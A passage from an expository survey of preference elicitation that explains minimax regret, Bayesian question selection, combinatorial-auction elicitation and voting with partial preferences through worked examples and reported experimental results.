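For the three laptops, the loop takes two rounds if A is the first competitor.

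| Round | Competitors on the list | Best option against the list | Its regret against the list | Adversary's choice | Regret against that choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 0 | B | 400 |
| 2 | A and B | B | 20 | A | 20 |

The minimax regret is at least the master problem's figure, because a short list can only leave out possible regrets, and at most the adversary's figure, because the user could take the current recommendation and lose no more than that. The software still has both limits if it runs out of time.

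Boutilier and colleagues tested the loop on a car rental problem and on a house-buying problem with 47,775,744 configurations and 160 parameters. It needed 63 competitors and 15 seconds for the cars, and seven competitors and half a second for the houses. The loop may have to list every option before it finishes, but this is less likely when the utility ranges are tight, because a few options then clearly beat the rest. The calculations also get faster over a series of questions because the software can reuse the list from the previous question.

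Comparison answers make the adversary's problem harder because the adversary can no longer set each parameter separately to its upper or lower limit. The programme has to choose the competitor and a whole utility function together. This means multiplying unknown utilities by yes-or-no choices, and Boutilier and colleagues replace these products with extra variables and linear constraints.

### Choosing the next question

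In the simplest of their strategies, "halve largest gap", the system asks whether the parameter with the widest range is above the midpoint of that range. With n parameters, every n questions at least halve an upper limit on the minimax regret. The guaranteed progress is slow, since 150 parameters could take 450 questions to reduce the limit to an eighth. The strategy also ignores which options exist, so the system may ask how much a customer would value a luxury sedan with a four-cylinder engine when the company has none.

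The "current solution" strategy considers only the parameters that affect the current recommendation or the adversary's choice, and asks about the one with the widest range. Suppose laptop C has sold out. The assistant would recommend B, and the adversary would choose A. B's value has the wider range, so the assistant asks, "Is B worth more than $1,090 to you?" If the shopper says yes, B is certainly better and the regret falls to zero. If the shopper says no, the regret is still $20, and the assistant next asks whether A is worth more than $900.

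For each problem, Boutilier and colleagues simulated 45 users who always answered accurately. For car rental, the initial minimax regret was about 18 per cent of the best option's utility. The current-solution strategy reduced it to under 2 per cent after 80 questions and almost to zero within 160. According to the paper, the car model had only 150 parameters in this test, so 160 questions is more than one per parameter. For the houses, about 120 questions reduced the regret from 40 per cent to under 5 per cent. The strategy of halving the largest gap did much worse on the cars.

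Calculating the exact minimax regret took 83 seconds per car question, but stopping after five seconds gave almost equally good questions. An even quicker strategy needs no regret calculation. The system finds the option with the highest possible utility and the one with the highest guaranteed utility, then asks about whichever utility in either option has the widest range. This took a tenth of a second per question and worked nearly as well. Boutilier and colleagues consider 160 questions reasonable for high-stakes decisions, but few people would answer that many to rent a car.

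Wang and Boutilier's *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* shows that a system can stall if it always chooses the question whose less helpful answer reduces regret the most. In the two-laptop example, a "no" to any bound query about B leaves the regret at $20, as does a "yes" to any bound query about A. Every question therefore has a worst-case improvement of zero, so the system stops asking even though a single answer could settle the choice.

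Wang and Boutilier's best strategy weights the two possible improvements by the probability of each answer. If every value in B's range is equally likely, the best question is whether B is worth more than $1,000. A "yes" has a 200/220 chance and would remove the whole $20 of regret, so the expected improvement is about $18. The probabilities affect only the choice of question, not the limit on the shopper's loss.

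The assistant could settle the matter with a single comparison query, asking whether the shopper prefers A or B. Boutilier and colleagues suggest always asking the user to compare the current recommendation with the adversary's choice, but they did not test this in 2006.

### Shrinking the set of possible utilities

Market researchers had already developed a similar approach for conjoint analysis, a kind of survey in which people compare products described by their attributes. The researcher uses the answers to estimate how much weight people give each attribute. In the polyhedral version by Olivier Toubia and colleagues, the possible weights form a polyhedron, a region with flat sides. Each answer cuts off part of it, and the software chooses questions likely to shrink it quickly. The software then bases its recommendation on a point near the middle of what remains.

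Halving the largest gap is a special case of this method in which the region is a box, so polyhedral questions can have the same weakness. If every available laptop has the same screen, learning how much the shopper would pay for a larger one shrinks the region without helping to choose a laptop. Conjoint surveys usually ask only about ten questions to avoid tiring people, which leaves little room for irrelevant ones.

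### Using probabilities

A Bayesian system gives each possible utility function a probability, usually based on what earlier users wanted. It recommends the option with the highest expected utility and updates the probabilities after each answer. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, choose questions by their expected value of information:

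EVOI(q) = Σ over answers r of P(r) × EU*(after r) − EU*(now)

Here P(r) is the probability of answer r to question q, and EU* is the expected utility of the best recommendation at that point. The formula gives a question zero value if the system would make the same recommendation whatever the answer. It accounts for only the next question, because planning a whole sequence is much harder.

For the two laptops, suppose every value in each range is equally likely and the two values are independent. The assistant would recommend B, and the chance that the shopper prefers A is 1 in 220. Asking which laptop the shopper prefers would be worth about three cents on average. Minimax regret would justify spending up to $20 on the same question.

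Finding the best question is difficult in a large catalogue because a million items give about 500 billion pairs to compare. An earlier method starts with any pair, works out what the system would recommend after each answer, and uses those two recommendations as the next pair, repeating until the pair stops changing. It usually finds good questions, but each step searches the whole catalogue. Vendrov and colleagues instead let the attributes of the two items vary continuously, improve them by gradient ascent (repeated small changes that increase the expected value), and replace the resulting imaginary items with the nearest real ones. They also adapt the method to questions that mention only a few attributes, since people may struggle to compare complete descriptions.

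### Planning several questions together

Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, a later version of the housing paper from the first section, choose a whole set of comparison questions for the guarantee it will provide. In one version, the software solves

max over questions, min over answers, max over recommendations, min over utilities of u(x)

Read from left to right, the formula describes four steps: the software picks K questions, it gets the least helpful answers, it makes its best recommendation, and the user turns out to have the utilities that are worst for that recommendation among those that fit the answers. A second version minimises maximum regret instead. Choosing all the questions in advance suits paper questionnaires and studies in which everyone must get the same questions.

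Both versions of this problem are NP-hard. Even calculating how good the guarantee is for a fixed set of questions is NP-hard when there are only two options to recommend. Ten questions have 1,024 possible sequences of answers, and the full programme includes a recommendation for each. Vayanos and colleagues use a loop like the one above, which adds answer sequences only when they would lower the guarantee, but choosing ten questions still took over two hours on average.

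They also prove that questions cannot improve the worst-case utility when the software can blend options freely. Suppose one housing policy scores 1 for fairness and 0 for efficiency, another scores the reverse, and an official gives fairness a weight of w and efficiency 1 − w. Without asking anything, the software can guarantee a utility of 0.5 by blending the two policies equally. If the official then says that fairness matters at least as much as efficiency, the first policy still guarantees only 0.5, because w might be exactly 0.5. But the answer reduces the maximum regret from 0.5 to zero, so regret is a better guide to whether a question is worth asking in such cases.

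When each question can depend on earlier answers, Vayanos and colleagues plan only one question ahead. In simulations, this worked better than fixing the questions in advance. Ten adaptive questions scored 0.91 and ten fixed ones 0.78, on a scale where 0 is the worst-case utility with no questions and 1 is the utility with full knowledge.

Their housing experiment had 25 candidate policies for allocating homes to homeless people. They estimated each policy's effects from the records of 22,165 single adults and described it by 17 attributes: one for effectiveness, two for how easy the policy is to interpret, and 14 for fairness between groups. With questions fixed in advance, one well-chosen question led to a lower maximum regret than ten random questions typically did. With adaptive questions, seven were enough to find the best policy for all 50 simulated officials when their answers contained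 no errors. No real officials took part, and the simulated ones had linear utilities, as the method assumes.

### Is minimax regret too cautious?

The difference between three cents and $20 illustrates the main objection to minimax regret. A system that considers only the worst case may ask questions that almost never help. If it has to stop early, it may also give up a large, likely gain to avoid an unlikely loss. Bayesian critics argue that a decision-maker should estimate the probabilities, even roughly, instead of acting as though the worst case were certain.

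Another objection is that adding an option can change the choice between two others. In the made-up example below, the software knows that the shopper is either a gamer or an office worker, but not which.

| Laptop | Value to a gamer | Value to an office worker | Maximum regret without F | Maximum regret with F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 10 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| E | 6 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| F | 0 | 12 | not available | 10 |

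Without F, the software recommends D. When F becomes available, it recommends E, although nothing about D or E has changed. This seems irrational if regret is supposed to measure how good a laptop is, but makes more sense if regret measures how much a shopper could lose because their utilities are uncertain. Adding F increases what an office worker could lose from a bad recommendation. The software can also resolve the problem by asking what the shopper will use the laptop for.

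Boutilier and colleagues give several replies to the charge of excessive caution. Realistic probabilities over the utilities of many different users are hard to get, while upper and lower limits on those utilities are easier. The expected loss also cannot exceed the maximum regret, whatever the true probabilities are. Finally, some clients want a guarantee. They report that procurement buyers objected to software that might miss possible savings, even when this was unlikely.

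Their main reply is that caution matters little if a few questions can bring the regret close to zero. This is less convincing for the car rental problem, where about half of the 160 questions were spent removing the last two percentage points of regret. They measured the largest possible loss rather than the simulated users' actual loss, so their results do not show whether the last 80 or so questions improved anyone's recommendation.

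In simulations by Vayanos and colleagues, their adaptive minimax-regret method recommended an option that ranked 1.72 in the user's true ordering, where 1 is the best, averaged over different numbers of questions. The best of five rival methods, which uses Bayesian updating, averaged 1.95, and random questions averaged 2.56. In these tests, protecting against the worst case did not make the typical recommendation worse. In a separate set of tests, the version of their method that maximises worst-case utility averaged a rank of 4.32 after ten questions, slightly behind the same Bayesian rival at 4.00. These results don't show how the methods would compare with a good prior from real customers, which should give a Bayesian system its greatest advantage.

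### When an answer is wrong

The minimax regret guarantee holds only if every answer is correct. Suppose the shopper prefers B but clicks on A by mistake. The assistant then recommends A and calculates a maximum regret of zero, although the true loss could be as much as $400. Later questions may not reveal the error, because Boutilier and colleagues designed their strategies never to ask a question whose answer could contradict earlier ones.

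Basic polyhedral methods have the same problem. A wrong answer cuts off the part of the region that contains the true weights, and later correct answers may then leave no possible weights. Some versions allow a limited number of wrong answers or give each answer a probability of being wrong.

Vayanos and colleagues limit the total size of the errors instead. If a user says that x is better than y, the software concludes only that u(x) ≥ u(y) − ε, and the values of ε across all questions can total at most a budget Γ. With a budget of $10, a shopper who chooses laptop A might value B up to $10 more. A then has a maximum regret of $10 and B still has $20, so the assistant recommends A. With a budget of $50, A has a maximum regret of $50 and B still has $20, so the assistant recommends B despite the answer. This approach allows for small errors between options of similar value, but a single large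 error can exceed the budget. In the housing experiment, errors in the answers could cause the policy recommended after seven questions to rank as low as sixth.

Bayesian systems can treat every answer as evidence that may be wrong. In the logistic model that Vendrov and colleagues use, the probability of choosing x over y is

1 / (1 + e^(−(u(x) − u(y))/τ))

where τ sets how noisy the answers are. If τ is $50, a shopper who values B $100 more than A chooses B 88 per cent of the time. A wrong answer makes the true utilities seem less likely but does not rule them out, so later answers can correct it. The model does assume that errors are independent. If a shopper misunderstands what "16 GB of memory" means, the same error may affect every answer, and asking more questions could make the system more confident in the wrong weights.

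### Learning to build a good solution

In many problems, there are too many possible solutions to list, so the system has to construct one. A delivery company planning a route is an example. Constructive preference elicitation learns the weights that a user gives to goals such as short distance and low fuel use, then uses an optimisation program to build the best solution for those weights. Earlier methods also used the optimiser to build the solutions they asked users to compare, which could make users wait a long time between questions.

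Defresne, Mandi and Guns (2025), in *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization*, avoid this delay by generating 10,000 random solutions in advance. These solutions may break some constraints, such as the minimum reward a route must collect, as long as a user can still compare them meaningfully. The optimiser enforces all the constraints when it builds the final solution.

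Their system keeps 25 different estimates of the user's weights. For each solution in the pool, it calculates the average of the 25 predicted utilities and their variance, which shows how much the estimates disagree. It then scores the solution as

(1 − γ) × average + γ × disagreement

where γ is 1 for the first question, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on. Early questions therefore explore uncertain solutions, and later ones concentrate on good solutions. For routing, the system first sorts the pool into five clusters of similar solutions. It picks two clusters at random and asks the user to compare the highest-scoring solution from each.

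The system fits the weights that make all the user's choices so far most probable under a logistic model. The less probable a choice was under the current weights, the more it changes them. No answer permanently excludes any weights, so the method can recover from mistakes.

Defresne and colleagues tested the system on configuring a PC and on a routing problem in which a driver can skip cities for a penalty. Each test had 20 simulated users, who answered up to 100 questions and sometimes made mistakes or expressed no preference. The table compares the new method with two earlier ones. "Loss" is how far the final solution falls short of the user's true best solution, and a user counts as satisfied if they are indifferent between those two solutions.

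| Task | Method | Average loss | Questions to reach a 10% loss | Satisfied users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC configuration | SetMargin | 4.9% | 62 | 75% |
| PC configuration | Choice Perceptron | 6.6% | 51 | 55% |
| PC configuration | New method | 2.2% | 50 | 80% |
| Routing, 10 stops | Choice Perceptron | 2.7% | 66 | 75% |
| Routing, 10 stops | New method | 0.5% | 20 | 100% |

The new method was also much faster. With 20 stops, the Choice Perceptron took 52 seconds to choose a question, and the new method took 0.004 seconds. With 100 stops, the Choice Perceptron failed to find a question within five minutes. The new method generated its pool for that problem in advance, in less than 20 minutes.

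The choice of questions had a large effect on the average loss. When the system scored PC configurations only by disagreement, the loss rose from 2.2 to 8.0 per cent. This matches the car rental results, where asking about the widest range did badly because it did not account for which options were worth considering. Without clusters, 98 per cent of the routing questions compared similar routes, and the average loss rose from 0.5 to 13.5 per cent.

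These losses are not comparable with the maximum regret in the car rental tests. Defresne and colleagues could measure them only because they had created the users and knew their true weights. With a real user, the system has no upper limit on the loss, so it cannot tell when further questions are no longer worthwhile. Defresne and colleagues ran every test for 100 questions and list a stopping rule as future work. Minimax regret provides such a rule, but only if the answers are correct.

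*Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (Foschini, Defresne and colleagues) applies constructive elicitation to explaining how to solve a puzzle. A Sudoku step may have one explanation that uses four known numbers and three rules, and another that uses eight numbers and one rule. The first is shorter, but the second may be easier to follow, and the system has to learn which kind a user prefers. Foschini and colleagues noticed that the existing method often offered a second explanation that was no better than the first in any respect, so the system learned nothing from the user's answer. Their version requires the second explanation to be better in at least one way, and looks for differences in features that seem important or that earlier questions have neglected. It produced better explanations than the standard method for simulated users and for real people in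 a Sudoku test.

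## How can a mechanism ask several agents only the questions that matter?

When several agents compete, one agent's answers can make questions to another unnecessary. For example, if splitting two items between two bidders is worth at least 9, and bidder 1 values the pair at no more than 8, the seller doesn't need to ask bidder 1 exactly how much the pair is worth to them.

### An auctioneer that keeps bounds

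*Preference elicitation in combinatorial auctions* (Conen and Sandholm, 2010) describes a program that chooses questions this way. For each bidder, the program stores a lower and an upper limit on the value of every bundle, and it links two bundles when it knows which one the bidder prefers. Before the first question, every lower limit is 0 and every upper limit is infinite. The only links at that point come from free disposal, and they join each bundle to the smaller bundles it contains.

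The program uses the links to apply each answer to other bundles. A new upper limit on a bundle's value also applies to every bundle the bidder likes less, and a new lower limit applies to every bundle the bidder likes more. The program then discards any division of the items that another division is certain to equal or beat. It stops when one division remains, or when all the remaining ones have the same known value. *Preference elicitation in combinatorial auctions* also allows it to stop once the remaining values are close enough.

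In the made-up example below, each bidder starts by saying that A and B together are worth at most 8, so each item alone is also worth at most 8. The table shows the possible welfare from each division of the items as the bidders answer more questions.

| Latest answer | A to bidder 1, B to bidder 2 | B to bidder 1, A to bidder 2 | Both to bidder 1 | Both to bidder 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both bidders: the pair is worth at most 8 | 0 to 16 | 0 to 16 | 0 to 8 | 0 to 8 |
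| Bidder 1: A is worth 5 to 7 | 5 to 15 | 0 to 16 | 5 to 8 | 0 to 8 |
| Bidder 2: B is worth 4 to 6 | 9 to 13 | 0 to 16 | Discarded | Discarded |
| Bidder 1: B is worth at most 2 | 9 to 13 | 0 to 10 | | |
| Bidder 2: A is worth at most 2 | 9 to 13 | Discarded | | |

The auctioneer has found the best division without learning any bundle's exact value. The two bidders' lower limits, 5 and 4, add up to 9, which rules out selling both items to one bidder for up to 8. Neither limit would be enough alone. The last answer is more precise than necessary, since the auctioneer only needed to know that A is worth no more than 7 to bidder 2.

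Two comparison queries could replace the last two answers. If bidder 1 prefers A to B and bidder 2 prefers B to A, both would be worse off if bidder 1 got B and bidder 2 got A, so the program can discard that division without any numbers. To compare two divisions, the program adds up the smallest possible gain for each bidder. After the second row, for example, A is worth at least 5 to bidder 1 and B at most 8, so based on these limits alone, bidder 1 could lose as much as 3 by getting A instead of B. If bidder 1 has said that it prefers A, the program counts its smallest possible gain as zero instead.

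The opening question about the pair is hard to avoid. Hudson and Sandholm prove that any method must find an upper limit on how much each bidder values the full set of items, unless that bidder receives all of them. Without this limit, the bidder might value the full set at more than the best division found so far is worth. They also prove that, with two or more bidders, at least one of the shortest possible series of value queries includes asking every bidder for the value of the full set.

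### Starting from each bidder's favourites

Conen and Sandholm (2002), in *Partial-revelation VCG mechanism for combinatorial auctions*, propose a different method, in which the auctioneer asks each bidder for its bundles in order of preference. In one of Hudson and Sandholm's examples, bidder 1 values A and B together at 8, A at 4 and B at 3. Bidder 2 values the pair at 9, B at 6 and A at 1. The auctioneer considers combinations of their choices from the highest total value down, even if they use an item twice:

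| Bidder 1 gets | Bidder 2 gets | Total value | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A and B | 17 | No |
| A and B | B | 14 | No |
| A | A and B | 13 | No |
| B | A and B | 12 | No |
| A | B | 10 | Yes |

The first possible combination is the best one, because every combination with a higher total is impossible. Conen and Sandholm prove that no other search using the same kinds of information can, in every auction, make fewer checks of whether a combination is possible. The auctioneer may still have to learn every value, as happens in their worst-case example.

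The number of impossible combinations grows quickly with the number of bidders. With four items and two bidders, there are 256 combinations of bundles and 16 ways to divide the items. With five bidders, there are 1,048,576 combinations and only 625 divisions. In Hudson and Sandholm's tests, the method saved a smaller share of the questions as more bidders joined. The approach based on bounds avoids this problem because it considers only possible divisions.

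### How many questions this saves

Hudson and Sandholm tested several ways of choosing questions, averaging ten random auctions for each combination of items and bidders. With two bidders and ten items, stating every value would take 2,046 answers. Picking value queries at random saved almost nothing, even though the program skipped any whose answer it could already infer. If Q is the total number of value queries and q is the smallest number that would settle the auction, they prove that random questioning takes at most

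q(Q + 1)/(q + 1)

queries on average. The problem resembles drawing balls from a bag until all the red ones are out, because the last useful question is likely to come near the end. If 100 of the 2,046 queries would be enough, the formula guarantees an average of no more than about 2,027.

Random questioning became much more effective when the program asked a bidder about a bundle only if at least one remaining division gave the bidder that bundle. This rule reduced the average to 361 queries. The share of values the program needed still fell as the number of items grew, and did not rise with the number of bidders.

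The rule occasionally excludes a useful question. Suppose bidder 2 would pay 100 for everything. The only alternatives give bidder 1 one of two small bundles, each of which could be worth as much as 100 to bidder 1, and leave bidder 2 with items it values at 50. If a larger bundle that contains both small ones is worth only 40 to bidder 1, each alternative is worth at most 90. The mechanism could then rule out both alternatives with one question about the larger bundle, even though bidder 1 cannot win that bundle. Hudson and Sandholm prove that in such cases the rule at most doubles the expected number of questions.

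A more elaborate rule, which Conen and Sandholm had proposed earlier, did worse. It asked about the bundle that appeared in the most remaining divisions. But with two bidders, every bundle initially appears in exactly one division, because the other bidder gets the rest, so the result depended on how the program broke ties. When it chose smaller bundles first, it asked for every value, and when it chose larger ones first, it asked for about half. This is probably because a large bundle's value puts an upper limit on the value of every smaller bundle inside it, while a small bundle's value gives only lower limits for larger bundles. The program needs an upper limit on a division's value before it can discard that division.

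The table shows results for two bidders when the program also used other kinds of question. A comparison query again counts a tenth as much as a value query. Finding a bundle's exact upper limit counts as 1, as does finding its exact lower limit, so full information counts as 2 per bundle.

| Questions | Items | Average cost | Cost of full information | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 10 | 361 | 2,046 | 17.6% |
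| Values and comparisons | 10 | 324 | 2,046 | 15.8% |
| Bounds | 8 | 230 | 1,020 | 22.5% |
| Bounds and comparisons | 8 | 172 | 1,020 | 16.9% |

To get bounds, the program asked bidders to do a fifth of the work at a time. It chose the request expected to tighten the bounds most, counting only bundles that a bidder could still receive. Comparisons saved more when the program combined them with bounds than with exact values.

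These savings do not make large auctions manageable. With only ten items, the average of 361 queries is about 180 per bidder, well above the practical limit of 100 mentioned in the first section. The share of values needed falls as items are added, but the number of bundles roughly doubles with each item. The program also stores every bundle separately, so with thirty items it would need more than a billion entries and 16 billion links for each bidder. A ten-item test run that combined bounds and comparisons took more than two days.

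The valuations were also highly artificial. Hudson and Sandholm had no real data, and existing generators produced bidders who wanted only a few bundles, which left little to elicit. Their generator picked bundles in random order and gave each one a random whole number between its current limits, up to a maximum of 10 million. The valuations included both complements and substitutes, but were not based on any real structure, such as an airline's timetable. In a real auction, many ways of dividing the items might be almost equally good, and ruling out all but the best could take many more questions. The simulated bidders also never made mistakes.

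*Constructing and Clearing Combinatorial Auctions Using Preference Elicitation* (Smith, Sandholm and Simmons, 2002) found a similar pattern in a less abstract setting, where robots exchange exploration tasks. A robot may have to solve a difficult planning problem to value a set of tasks, so each avoided question saves computation. Elicitation reduced the number of bids the robots had to evaluate, and the share they had to evaluate was smaller in larger problems.

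### Choosing a winner from partly known votes

Without money, a mechanism needs another way to weigh one agent's preferences against another's. Many voting rules do this by giving points for positions in a ranking. Under the Borda count, an option gets no points for last place, one for second last, and so on. *Preference elicitation and robust winner determination for single- and multi-winner social choice* (Lu and Boutilier, 2020) uses minimax regret, described in the previous section, to choose a winner when the software knows only parts of the voters' rankings. An option's maximum regret is the largest number of points by which it could trail another option once the rankings are complete.

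Suppose three friends are choosing between a museum, a park and a zoo. The table shows the completed rankings that would be worst for the museum when it is compared with the park.

| Friend | What the software knows | Worst case for the museum | Park's points minus museum's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Museum, then park, then zoo | Museum, park, zoo | −1 |
| 2 | Museum above zoo | Park, museum, zoo | 1 |
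| 3 | Park above zoo | Park, zoo, museum | 2 |

The museum could lose to the park by at most two points, and it cannot lose to the zoo. The park could trail by as many as four points and the zoo by as many as six, so the software recommends the museum for now. It then asks friend 3 to choose between the museum and the park. If friend 3 prefers the museum, the museum's maximum regret falls to zero and the vote is over. Otherwise, the software asks friend 2 the same question, and either answer settles the result. The software never has to find out exactly where friends 2 and 3 rank the zoo.

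This is the current-solution strategy from the previous section, adapted to several voters. The software looks for the voter and question that could most reduce the strongest rival's possible lead over its recommendation. If it already knows whether a voter prefers the recommendation or the rival, it may ask about a third option that could rank between them, because whether it does affects the difference in their points.

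Lu and Boutilier contrast regret with an older approach that identifies "possible" winners, which win in at least one completion of the votes, and "necessary" winners, which win in all of them. There may be many possible winners and no necessary one, so this approach often gives no recommendation. Choosing by regret always gives one, but it may be an option that cannot win. In one of their examples, with numbers added here, option b is certain to score 20, and either a or c will score at least 21, but which one is unknown. Option b would score at most 11 points less than the winner, while a or c could score 21 less. Some people may object to a voting system that picks an option certain to lose, even if it is the safest compromise.

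They tested the method on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi and on 3,662 ballots from a 2002 Irish election with twelve candidates. The table gives the average number of questions per voter needed to prove which option wins under the Borda count. The "most informative" strategy chooses comparisons that reveal as much as possible about voters' rankings, whether or not those comparisons could affect the winner. When the questions are about a voter's next favourite, this strategy asks everyone for a first choice, then everyone for a second, and so on.

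| Data | Question | Regret-based | Most informative | Random | Full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Comparison | 11.82 | 20.64 | 20.63 | 25 |
| Irish election | Comparison | 18.57 | 31.82 | 31.22 | 33 |
| Sushi | Next favourite | 3.40 | 4.18 | 5.50 | 9 |
| Irish election | Next favourite | 5.47 | 6.91 | 8.38 | 11 |

Choosing the most informative comparisons worked no better than choosing them at random, which suggests that learning more about the voters is of little use unless it could change the result. The regret-based method also found a reasonably safe winner much faster. In the Irish election, it needed 5.82 comparisons per voter to reduce the maximum regret to 18 per cent of its initial level, compared with 24.03 for random comparisons.

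The ballots came from real voters, but software answered the questions by looking up their rankings, so the tests do not measure the mistakes people might make when answering. The Irish data include only the voters who ranked all twelve candidates, about 8 per cent of the total, and the others may have had less settled preferences. Voters may also have to wait for one another's answers, which might suit a few friends choosing a restaurant but would be difficult in a national election.

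The number of questions saved depends on how similar the voters' rankings are. In tests with 100 simulated voters and twenty options, the method needed more questions as the rankings became more varied, and it needed almost complete rankings when they were nearly uniformly random. This fits the theory, since some voting rules, including Borda, require almost as much communication as full rankings in the worst case. But a mechanism can ask a large electorate fewer questions if an approximate winner is acceptable. Lu and Boutilier describe a result by Lee and colleagues in which the number of comparisons needed to find an approximate winner with high probability does not depend on the number of voters.

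### Preferences along a line

When preferences have a known structure, the software can ask fewer questions, even in the worst case. *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* (Conitzer, 2014) studies options that lie along a line, such as budgets or temperatures. A person's preferences are single-peaked if, on each side of their favourite, they prefer options closer to it. Someone whose favourite temperature is 21 degrees must prefer 20 to 19, but may prefer 19 to 22 if they mind being too warm more than being too cold.

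Suppose an office is choosing a temperature from 16 to 23 degrees. The software first finds each person's favourite by binary search:

1. "19 or 20?" The person says 20, so the favourite is at least 20.
2. "21 or 22?" The person says 21, so it is 20 or 21.
3. "20 or 21?" The person says 21, which is the favourite.

The second choice must be next to the favourite, so the software asks, "20 or 22?" If the answer is 20, the third choice must be 19 or 22. The software continues until it reaches one end of the range, which settles the order of the remaining temperatures. For m options, this takes at most m − 2 + ⌈log₂ m⌉ comparisons, where ⌈log₂ m⌉ is log₂ m rounded up. Here that is at most nine, compared with up to 17 for MergeSort, a standard sorting method that works for any ranking.

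Finding the group's choice takes even fewer questions. With an odd number of people, the median of their favourites beats every other option in a majority vote. Three questions per person are therefore enough for the office, and the software doesn't have to ask whether someone whose favourite is 21 prefers 19 or 22.

Sometimes the software lacks the order of the options. It may have no data on where election candidates stand, for example, and entering their positions by hand could seem biased. Conitzer shows that one other voter's complete ranking can help. Suppose the software has Dana's ranking and has found Eli's favourite candidate. Another candidate lies between Dana's favourite and Eli's exactly when each voter prefers that candidate to the other voter's favourite. Dana and Eli must rank the candidates between their favourites in opposite orders, so the software reverses that part of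 Dana's ranking to start Eli's, then inserts the other candidates one by one.

This method takes at most 4m − 6 comparisons for m candidates. That limit grows more slowly than MergeSort's, but it is lower only when there are more than 25 candidates. With 100 candidates, this method takes at most 394 comparisons and MergeSort takes at most 573. If the software knew the candidates' order, it would need at most 105.

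If the mechanism knows the distances between options and each person always prefers the closer option, it needs even fewer questions. Each comparison shows which side of the midpoint between two options the person is on, so a binary search among the midpoints finds the whole ranking in a number of questions that grows with log m.

Conitzer knew of no empirical studies of how often voters' preferences are single-peaked. The assumption that they are is more plausible when voters choose a budget than when they choose among candidates, who may be left-wing on social issues and right-wing on economic ones.

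### Searching and asking in turn

In many group decisions, the software has to build a plan from several choices instead of picking from a short list. Mirco Gelain and colleagues studied constraint problems in which some preferences are missing, perhaps because participants want to keep them private. Their algorithms alternate between searching for a good solution and asking for the preferences that could affect it. The goal is a necessarily optimal solution, one that is best whatever the missing preferences are.

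One version uses fuzzy constraints, in which each part of a solution gets a score from 0 to 1 and the whole solution gets the lowest of those scores. Suppose three people are choosing a day for a meeting.

| Day | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.6 | Unknown | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Tuesday | 0.3 | Unknown | Unknown | 0.3 |
| Wednesday | Unknown | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

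Monday could be the best day, so the software asks Ben about it. If he gives it 0.7, Monday's score is 0.6. Neither of the other days can exceed 0.5, so the software can stop after asking for one of the four missing scores. If Ben gives Monday 0.4 instead, Wednesday might be better, so the software asks Ana about Wednesday next.

The same reasoning helps when the group also has to choose a room and an agenda. The software builds plans one choice at a time and abandons a partial plan if its highest possible score is no higher than the score of the best complete plan found so far. Adding a room cannot raise Tuesday's score above 0.3, so once the software has a complete plan for Monday that scores 0.6, it can ignore every plan for Tuesday without asking about rooms.

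In Gelain and colleagues' experiments, the best algorithms needed only a small fraction of the missing preferences. The researchers also measured the work needed to produce the answers. For example, a person asked for the lowest of their five missing scores gives one number but may have to work out all five.

### Voting on linked issues

Groups often vote separately on issues that affect one another. Ten yes-or-no issues have 1,024 possible outcomes, too many for a voter to rank, while ten separate questions are easy to answer. But a voter's answer on one issue may depend on how the others are decided.

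Suppose three residents are voting on whether their town should build a pool, a library and a park. Each wants a different pair of projects, and they all think building all three would be the worst outcome because of the cost.

| Resident | Pool | Library | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 |

The town builds all three projects, although nobody voted for that combination and everyone ranks it last. This is an example of the paradox of multiple elections. Each resident assumed the other votes would go their way, and the ballot gave them no way to say they wanted the park only if one of the other projects failed.

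Voting on one issue at a time and announcing each result can prevent this. Once the pool and library have passed, all three residents will vote against the park. The last vote is always between two complete outcomes, so an outcome that everyone ranks last cannot win if people vote for what they prefer. But the earlier questions may still be hard to answer, because a resident voting on the pool has to guess whether the library and park will both pass.

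CP-nets, the conditional rankings described earlier, show when this problem does not arise. Suppose three friends are choosing one main course and one wine to share. Their preferences for the main course do not depend on the wine, but some of their preferences for wine depend on the main course.

| Friend | Preferred main course | Preferred wine with meat | Preferred wine with fish |
|---|---|---|---|
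| 1 | Meat | Red | White |
| 2 | Meat | White | White |
| 3 | Fish | Red | White |

If they vote on both issues at once, each with their favourite dinner in mind, meat and white wine both win by two votes to one. But two of the three friends prefer red wine with meat, including Friend 3, who voted for white only because of the fish. If they choose the main course first, meat wins, and then red wine wins by two votes to one. Each friend answers two questions, both with a clear answer, and nobody has to say which wine they would want with fish.

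This works if all the voters' networks fit a common order, so that nobody's preference on an issue depends on a later one. If one friend chooses the wine to match the food and another chooses the food to match the wine, no order suits both. The organisers could combine food and wine into a single vote on four dinners, but the number of options grows quickly as they combine more issues.

Issue-by-issue voting can also give a bad result when the issues are independent. Suppose each of the three town projects is worth 3 to a different resident and −1 to each of the other two. Every project loses by two votes to one, whatever order the town votes in. Yet building all three would make every resident better off by 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. The CP-nets cannot show this because they do not record how much each issue matters. Asking the residents whether they prefer all three projects or none would uncover it,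 but with ten issues the organisers would have to know which of the 1,024 packages to ask about.

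## How do auctions find good allocations with a limited number of rounds?

A program that keeps bounds on every bundle, like the one in the previous section, becomes impractical at around ten items. In larger auctions, sellers usually rely on prices. The auctioneer posts a price for each item, every bidder names the bundle it wants most at those prices, and the auctioneer adjusts the prices and asks again. Every bidder therefore answers one demand query per round.

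The table shows how this could work in the three-slot auction from the first section. Prices start at $800 per slot, and the auctioneer adds $400 to the price of any slot that both airlines want.

| Round | Price of A | Price of B | Price of C | Airline 1 wants | Airline 2 wants | Both want |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 800 | 800 | A, B and C | C | C |
| 2 | 800 | 800 | 1,200 | A and B | B | B |
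| 3 | 800 | 1,200 | 1,200 | A and B | A | A |
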